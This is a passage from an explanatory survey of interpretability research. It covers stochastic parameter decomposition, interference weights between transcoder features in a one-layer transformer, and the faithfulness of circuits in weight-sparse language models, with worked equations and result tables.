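$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309\\ 0 & 0.951 & 0.588 & -0.588 & -0.951\end{pmatrix}.$$

A matrix with two rows has rank at most two, so the SVD splits it into at most two parts. Here the rows are perpendicular and have the same length, so one valid split is the top row and the bottom row, each of which mixes all five features. The two singular values are equal, so rotating the pair by any angle gives another valid split.

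SPD can instead return the five columns, each as a separate component:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i e_i^\top,$$

where $w_i$ is column $i$ and $e_i$ reads feature $i$ alone. If only feature 3 is active, the output is $(-0.809,\ 0.588)$. The SVD needs both of its parts to produce this, while the column split needs one component and the other four contribute nothing.

SPD can use more than five components, but the importance penalty discourages it. If SPD split a column into two halves, the network would need both whenever the feature was active, and the penalty would double. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 components for this network. Five matched the columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

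However, the choice of five columns depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose features 1 and 2 were always active together, with the same value. Their two columns could then also be written as

$$\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(e_1+e_2)^\top + \tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top.$$

The right-hand component reads the difference between the two features, which is always zero, so it would be unnecessary for every input. SPD would split the matrix this way rather than into columns, although the matrix is exactly the same. SPD therefore meets only part of Heimersheim's condition. Its components have to add up to the model's weights, but researchers still need representative inputs to find them.

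### Results on toy networks

Both methods recovered the columns of small superposition networks, but APD made them too short:

| Toy network | APD: cosine similarity | APD: relative length | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The figures compare each column with the best-matching component. SPD avoids the shrinkage because it penalises importance, whereas APD's simplicity penalty applies to the size of the weights.

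Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between the two halves of these networks. An SAE or transcoder could split this trivial step into finer and finer features as its dictionary grew. In the smaller network, SPD found only two components for the identity matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. APD failed on this network. The two components are needed on nearly every input, so their individual directions are arbitrary and only their sum is meaningful.

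A harder toy network has 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, and learns to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. Both methods split the neurons' input matrix into 100 components, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 components, while SPD found 50 that were generally active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as one component of rank 50. They attribute APD's result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. But SPD also returns about 100 components if the importance penalty is too strong, though it then reproduces the network's output less well. The researchers were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so this network is a weaker test than the pentagon, where the correct answer is clear.

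SPD also decomposed a version with the neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD struggled with more than two. The results for these deeper networks still varied with the random starting point. Each SPD component belongs to a single matrix, so someone has to group the components that work together. Researchers know the right groups in toy networks but not in a language model.

### From toy networks toward transformers

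In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose gradients rather than weights. For each input, they compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the network's output on that input and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then look for a small set of directions in weight space such that each gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them. On a network that represents five features in two dimensions, they recovered all five features, with a reconstruction error of 19%.

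They also applied the method to one attention layer of a small model trained on children's stories. Many of the 100 directions were readable. For example, one was most relevant after "Once upon", where the next word is "a", and another after "Thank", where the next word is "you". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and the directions do not have to add up to the weights, so even a set of readable directions could omit much of what the layer does. The method also assumes that the effects of small changes to the weights predict the effects of large ones. This assumption held well in the toy networks but may fail elsewhere.

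*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts SPD to text. The original version predicts a component's importance only from that component's reading at one position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" could give the same reading even if only the later one helps predict what follows. The paper therefore adds a small attention network that lets the predicted importance depend on other tokens.

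In a two-layer transformer trained only to copy tokens as induction heads do, SPD recovered the expected two steps. It needed one component for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix, and 11 for the second layer's value matrix, which must carry the identity of the copied token. The decomposed model's outputs closely matched the original's even though its first-layer attention patterns did not (a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer).

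Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, but on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active components. Two in the first MLP layer responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely in that athlete's sentence and had little effect on the other. The model still produced "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the step from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

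The edit changed the original weights, so its effect is good evidence that the directions matter in GPT-2. It is much weaker evidence that they are the model's natural units, because two sentences place few constraints on a decomposition. Christensen and Smith also warn that SPD can add new computations to components that the examples don't use. They reduced this risk by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training.

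### Whether decomposing weights explains feature geometry

Braun and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to explain feature geometry too. They think the SAE feature for Albert Einstein points partly toward physics because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction. Describing these mechanisms would then explain the direction, and researchers would not need a separate theory of how features are arranged.

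The argument is somewhat persuasive. If a layer advanced the day of the week by rotating the circle that represents the days, a transcoder might need a separate feature for each day. A parameter decomposition could describe the step as one rotation, which would also explain why the layer's computation depends on the order of the days.

But a correct decomposition can leave geometry unexplained, as it does with the pentagon. SPD's five components write along the five directions that point to the pentagon's corners. They give the position of each corner but not the reason the corners are evenly spaced. That explanation came from studying how sparse the features are and how much they interfere with one another. Mendel's objection to the decoder matrix applies equally to this list of positions.

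The claim is also weaker for geometry that the network doesn't use. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers, so the components that do this arithmetic may not involve the circle. The circle's shape would then have to come from the statistics of the training text, which the weights reflect but don't explain.

The main toy networks in both papers could not test the claim, because they handle each input feature separately and contain no families of related features. The small network that Prieto and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 would be a better test, since it arranges the numbers in circles and fails without the circles. A successful decomposition would contain a few components that use the circles to add, whereas one that only listed 113 separate positions would leave the geometry unexplained.

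## Large weights that do nothing useful, 2025 to 2026

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for new units inside the weights. They can also keep the features that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder has already found and examine the weights between them. Elhage and colleagues did something similar with tokens in 2021, multiplying a model's matrices together so that the rows and columns of the product both corresponded to tokens. The same multiplication with features gives a virtual weight for every pair of features, which is the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and the other's encoder vector.

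A table of these numbers would describe how the model works on every input, not just on one prompt. But almost every number in it would be nonzero, because even unrelated features share the residual stream, and their vectors are almost never at exact right angles. Many of the weights between features could therefore be meaningless, even with a perfect set of features.

### Connections by chance

A rough estimate shows how large such weights can get. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 256 dimensions that is 0.0625, so a value of 0.3 would be very surprising for any one pair. But 4,096 writing directions and 4,096 reading directions form 16.8 million pairs. A normal distribution exceeds 5.3 standard deviations about once in 17 million draws, so the largest value by chance is about

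$$5.3 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.33.$$

Several hundred pairs would exceed 0.25. Anyone who sorted the table by size would find these accidents among the real connections.

A wider residual stream reduces the problem only slowly, because wider models usually have more features too. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. If each token had a random direction, there would be 2.5 billion pairs, and the largest cosine similarity between two tokens' directions would still be about 0.22 by chance.

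Trained directions are not random, so the accidents in a real model have some structure. Christopher Olah described where it comes from in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Imagine a large network with a separate unit for every feature, in which the ideal weight from input feature $i$ to output feature $j$ is $W^*_{ji}$. A smaller network stores these features along directions $x_i$ and $y_j$ of length 1, so it has to compress the weights as well:

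$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ji}\, y_j x_i^\top$$

The virtual weight from feature $k$ to feature $l$ is then

$$y_l^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ji}\,(y_l\cdot y_j)(x_i\cdot x_k).$$

One term of the sum is the ideal weight from $k$ to $l$, and the others leak in from other connections. For example, an ideal weight of 2 from $i$ to $j$ adds 0.5 to the weight from $k$ to $l$ if $k$ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with $i$ and $l$ has the same similarity with $j$. Olah noted that such leakage can sometimes help. It would help, for instance, where similar inputs should have similar effects.

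### Interference weights in a toy model

In 2025, Olah and colleagues studied this leakage by reinterpreting the 2022 toy model as a network that copies each feature to itself. The ideal virtual weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else. Nonzero weights between different features appear in $W^\top W$ only because the features share too few dimensions. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights.

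The pentagon shows that an interference weight can be large and still do little. The virtual weight between features that are not neighbours is −0.809, but the ReLU removes its effect whenever only one feature is active. When two features are active, both at value 1 and with no bias, the weight from feature 3 to feature 1 can increase or reduce the error. If features 1 and 3 are active, it cuts the output for feature 1 from 1 to 0.191, and removing it would lower the squared error by 0.65. If features 2 and 3 are active, it cancels a false signal from feature 2, and removing it would raise the squared error by 0.10. Averaged over all pairs of active features, the weight increases the squared error.

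Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal one, but estimating the ideal weights would mean training an enormous expanded network. The other counts a virtual weight as real if setting it to zero raises the loss, and as interference if it doesn't. Researchers can test this without knowing the ideal weights, but testing every weight in a large model takes far too much compute.

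Real weights were easy to tell from interference weights in a network that copied 100 features through 20 dimensions. When Olah and colleagues trained it twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained a network with 16 dimensions to imitate a more complicated circuit on 128 features, $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where the matrix $A$ contains about 200 real connections out of a possible 16,384. The real and interference weights in this network overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

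Measures that need less computation combine the size of a virtual weight with statistics from the data. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting that activation as zero on inputs where the target is inactive. A variant called TWERA gives more influence to inputs where the target is strongly active. These measures looked more promising when Olah and colleagues judged them by how much of the benefit to the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

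In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy model independently at Stanford. They reproduced its behavior consistently only after freezing the matrix that compresses the features. They also object that removing one weight at a time misses effects that appear when several are removed together. Their method learns a score for each weight. At each training step it keeps a random number of the highest-scoring weights, shrinks the rest toward zero and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The learned scores identified the real weights much better than size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights gave a lower loss than the intact network, which confirms that some of the others were harmful.

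### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

The toy models use artificial data. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer they trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream is 256 numbers wide, and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. The model has no biases and no normalization (a rescaling step that most transformers apply to activations), so between the nonlinear steps, every path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

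Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP's neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out all the paths. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in the text, 5,120 in all. This gives six families of virtual weights:

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Features | 21.0 million |
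| Features | Logits | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position, for each head | Logits | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position, for each head | Features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, for each head | Attention scores | 104.9 million |

The expanded version has about 331 million parameters, over 100 times the original model's 2.9 million. It produces exactly the same outputs as the original once the transcoder's error is added back.

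However, the virtual weights are not independent, because each is a product of vectors that thousands of other virtual weights also use. Turner and colleagues can remove a single virtual weight from the expanded version, but no edit to the original parameters would remove only that weight. An interference weight is therefore a side effect of fitting many useful connections into few dimensions, and more training could not simply correct it separately.

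### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Let $a$ be the vector of amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ the model's output probabilities. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_p(a)\bigr], \qquad \text{Var}_p(a) = \sum_t p_t a_t^2 - \Bigl(\sum_t p_t a_t\Bigr)^2,$$

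where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. This approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, using a quantity called Fisher information. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance is then zero. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

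where $s$ is the activation of the source. For a token, $s$ is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise.

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains how a large weight can do almost nothing. If a weight of 2 leads to a token with a probability of 0.00001, each occurrence of the source adds about 0.00002 to the weight's effectiveness. For a weight of 0.5 that leads to a token with a probability of 0.3, each occurrence adds 0.026, over a thousand times as much.

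Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, so a positive value means that the model needs it. For a weight that leads to a logit, the exact value is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ln\bigl(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Bigr],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if that is $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a weight of 2 raises a token's probability from 0.055 to 0.3. If a different token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.30 nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. If the predicted token does come next, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 nats. The weight is therefore helpful on average if its token comes next more than 15% of the time.

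A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating its average effect takes a lot of text. It also takes a lot of computation for weights that do not lead directly to the logits. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

### From "IN" to "utions"

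The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which names a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells and appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E" because its three main paths all give "E" a fairly high score, though none ranks it first. The direct path from the current token and position ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first.

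The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" anywhere in the training text, so the weight can only make the prediction worse. The damage is small because other paths lower the score of "utions". The weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible continuations in capitals. Both ends of the "utions" weight are tokens, so an imperfect transcoder cannot be the cause.

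But some large weights are helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lower the scores of tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the top of the list.

One feature fires at the ends of words in French and other European languages, and its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves these down, but other harmful weights remain mixed with the helpful ones near the top.

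Large weights can also be misleading when another contribution cancels their effect. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, mostly in repeated blocks of declarations. Position in the text has little net effect on this feature, because the contribution through its largest positive weights nearly cancels with the contribution through attention. Those weights alone would suggest that the feature tracks position. The weight from the line-break token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

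The most effective weights lead to a better explanation. Attention to nearby code raises the feature's input at both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. Reading the weights correctly required knowing how the feature's inputs combine on real text.

### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues tested how much of the expanded model is dispensable by removing weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on held-out text.

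| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all tokens. Removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse. Performance fell substantially when 99% of the weights were removed, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

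So most virtual weights are unnecessary, but the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues therefore asked how many are helpful. They began with 1,111 weights chosen to cover the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights hardly changed the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A researcher who studies only the most effective weights is therefore unlikely to be studying interference.

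Turner and colleagues also drew 7,765 weights at random and found that 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, while about 13% had no effect at all. This share means little on its own, because measurement noise around zero would also make about half of the remaining weights look helpful. They report that the share is still in the tens of percent when they count only the weights whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. But they averaged over a billion tokens, enough for even a negligible effect to be statistically significant.

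Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights hold 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that 13.6% hold 99%. In the whole model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights, and even 8 million is nearly three times the original parameter count.

The 90% estimate depends on only about 190 weights in the sample. A small sample is likely to miss the rarest and most helpful weights, so the true share could be lower. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing them together could have a different effect.

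### Looking for better units

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described with these tokens and features. They doubt that a better ranking of the weights would make much difference, because helpfulness already directly measures what such a ranking tries to predict. This argument is weaker if joint effects matter. Arora and colleagues learn scores that account for joint effects, but they test these scores on virtual weights only in the toy model.

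Turner and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a better basis, meaning a different set of units that would need fewer weights. Their example is a rule that tokens that end words are followed by tokens that begin new ones. If 50 tokens can end a word and 50 can begin one, connecting every ending to every beginning takes 2,500 weights. One intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" would need only 100, with 50 leading in and 50 leading out. All 2,500 weights could be helpful, so filtering some of them out could not produce the shorter description.

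In matrix terms, the intermediate unit is a rank-one component that reads from 50 tokens and writes to 50 others. Parameter decomposition searches for components of this kind, so it might find a better basis. There would still be some interference because, as Turner and colleagues point out, parameter components also have virtual weights between them, and these pass through the same narrow residual stream.

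Another option is to train the dictionary to have few connections. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (Drori, 2025) did this with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, using a learned mask to delete most of the virtual weights. Drori examined features from a version trained on a six-layer model with 70 million parameters, where the median feature had about 100 connections. Many of the features and connections seemed interpretable, but he doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries. Many features also stopped firing during training, which makes the results hard to judge. Feature splitting added connections too, because a later feature might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" where a single "animal" feature would be enough.

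### What carries over to larger models

The one-layer study is stronger evidence against reading weights by size than against reading them at all. The Chinese-text feature shows that some dense weights can be read directly, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) provides similar evidence from a much larger model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. It predicts the roles of SAE features from the weights alone, then checks the predictions by ablation. The features it displays had already passed three tests based on the weights, so they are not typical of the whole dictionary. But they suggest that researchers can find some readable connections without a dataset and then confirm them by experiment.

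Recognising interference from the weights alone is a harder problem. The number that links "IN" to "utions" is not enough to show that the link is useless. Researchers also need to know which tokens follow "IN" in real text and how the other paths affect the prediction. Stochastic parameter decomposition similarly needs representative inputs to choose among ways of splitting the same matrix. These limits make it less likely that anyone could recover a model's algorithm from its weights without data.

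Filtering out interference may also discard something important. Olah and colleagues note that interference weights are real connections, and that some researchers suspect they contribute to adversarial examples. An account that omits these weights might describe normal behavior well but fail to predict how an attacker could cause errors. Olah and colleagues think interference probably matters less for alignment than the useful weights do, but they are not fully convinced.

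It is unclear how dense larger models would be by the same measures. Researchers at Anthropic earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Interference would produce this pattern, but they did not measure how those weights affect the loss. In the one-layer model, the transcoder may account for part of the density, because some of its features are polysemantic. However, about 63% of the virtual weights don't involve the transcoder, so improving it would not change them.

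The small number of layers may matter more. A one-layer model cannot form induction heads, so it relies more on direct associations between particular tokens. A long list of these associations would look dense even without interference. Measuring helpfulness in a two-layer model with induction heads would show whether procedures that work for any token need fewer virtual weights.

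## Testing single weights in sparse and dense models, late 2025 to mid-2026

Another way to deal with interference weights is to train a model that can have only a few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models for Python code. A weight of zero has no effect, whatever the input, so it needs no explanation. The usefulness of the approach then depends on whether people can read the nonzero weights.

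### Training with most weights at zero

An ordinary training step changes every weight a little. After each step, Gao and colleagues also set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, ignoring signs. If only two of four entries may survive,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.1\\0.05&-0.7\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&-0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later training step makes it large enough. Training starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the share allowed to be nonzero over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also limit the activations at most points in the network, so that only a quarter can be nonzero.

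One part of the model stays dense, a table that adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible next token, depending only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret, and because of the table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

The zero weights also give meaning to individual coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. These coordinates are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. But rotating a sparse matrix usually makes many of its zeros nonzero, so a weight-sparse model has to use coordinates in which a few connections are enough.

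### Finding a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between the nodes.

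The search, called pruning, learns an on-off switch for every node. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. The search lowers both the task loss and the number of active nodes. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

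The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the input is `print("hello`, where the tokenizer treats `("` as one token.

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening token.
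3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. A positive value favours `")` and a negative value favours `')`.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these edges, and the other 32 may matter on other inputs. Only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

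Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction from a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the earlier tokens, so two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the prediction concerns the full model on inputs that the search for the circuit had not used.

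These examples are not typical, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They could only partially explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### The cost in capability

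In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

Part of the reason is that weights scattered across a matrix make poor use of the fastest circuits on chips such as the Nvidia H100. Those circuits multiply dense blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second, while the H100's more flexible circuits perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect such models to match the best dense ones.

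A post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that the main benefit is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. The remaining units can still overlap, though. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues often found one concept spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

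They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation marks from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect, and they describe the results as preliminary.

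### Readable circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of them did on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether they were faithful, meaning whether they showed what the full model was doing.

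The first test used a nonsensical task in which the right answer was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words about Leo. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "she" or "he" as the answer, needed about 10 nodes.

Choosing which nodes to keep when pruning a network is itself a kind of training. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and some choices may produce behavior that the full network never shows. The same problem arises in parameter decomposition when components cancel one another and a method removes them all at once.

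Drori also compared the circuits with the full models and found two parts that a person who studied only the circuits would describe wrongly. On the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and it works only because the remaining nodes respond to little except names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning.

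The most informative test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. In these sentences, the pronoun can be predicted either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on same-gender sentences, so it must have been relying mostly on the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced models that used only the second rule.

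Normalization may cause part of the problem, because pruning removes most of the signal and normalization then scales up what is left. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another, so this change did not solve the problem.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues kept them at their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which one should be able to give each discarded node any value it normally takes. They found that removing a circuit breaks the model, which shows that its nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the full model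 as in the circuit.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not fault weight-sparse training. The objection is also weaker against the bracket circuit, because the failure predicted from that circuit occurred in the full model. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems in that field and suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies the effect of the extraction method in models of about 416 million parameters, at five sparsity levels from fully dense to 90% zeros.

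### Removing one weight

Pruning starts from a task and removes most of the network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead leave the network intact except for one nonzero weight, and ask when the model needs that weight. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a body of text with and without the weight, and measure the KL divergence between the two predictions at every token.
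2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence, with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Give these passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes a short Python function that is true where the weight should matter. Repeat this to get 100 candidate rules.
4. Test each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, then by removing it only where the rule holds.

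Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the cross-entropy loss of the intact model and $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. The total effect of the weight is $\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0$. If $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ holds, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss with it restored only elsewhere, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{\text{CE}_f-\text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse}(f) = 1-\frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f}-\text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}},$$

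$$\text{score}(f) = \min\bigl(\text{recovery}(f),\ 1-\text{inverse}(f)\bigr).$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.000, and removing the weight raises it to 3.010. Restoring the weight where the rule holds gives 3.001, and restoring it everywhere else gives 3.009. The recovery is $1 - 0.001/0.010 = 0.9$ and the inverse is $1 - 0.009/0.010 = 0.1$. The score is therefore 0.9, and the rule accounts for nearly all the positions where the weight matters.

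A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. The coverage limit is needed because a rule that is always true explains nothing but gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A random rule that holds at 40% of positions would score about 0.4, so random rules within the limit should score no more than about 0.5.

The inverse adds less information than it seems to. If the effects at different positions add up, recovery and inverse sum to 1, and both halves of the score are the same number. In the published examples the sums are close to 1, with pairs such as 0.79 and 0.19, or 0.27 and 0.73.

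The score also does not penalise a rule for covering positions where the weight has no effect. If a weight matters only after "import", at 1% of positions, a rule that covers "import" and many unrelated words could still score close to 1. A high score therefore shows only that the rule includes the positions where the weight matters. Some published rules are nevertheless precise. The rule for one weight in the OpenAI model is that the current token is "import" or "from", and it has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

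### How many weights pass

A rule might fit only the passages given to the language model, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided each body of text into 12 parts. They wrote and selected the rules using one part, tested them on a second, and used the other ten for a stricter test. A weight passed the stricter test if its average score over the ten parts was at least 0.75 and reliably above a baseline for weights without a valid rule.

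| Model | Same text | One new part | Ten new parts (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new part. The strict rates are the safest to use because they depend least on which passages were in the test.

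The drop from 35.3% to 15.0% may also be partly due to a different sample. If the published margins are ordinary sampling errors, the 35.3% rate comes from about 150 weights and the 15.0% rate from about 440.

The two story models come from Drori. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the sparse one as having a sparse core and a dense output head, which they say loses less capability than fully sparse training. Drori's post describes only sparse models trained with bridges to a separate dense model and does not mention a dense output head. The test covers only MLP weights, so weights in an output head would not count toward the rates.

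Some of the gap between the two story models could come from width rather than sparsity, though. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say the models have the same architecture, but the only dense model in Drori's post has a residual stream 128 numbers wide. The sparse model that best matches their description, with about 98% of its weights at zero, has a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide.

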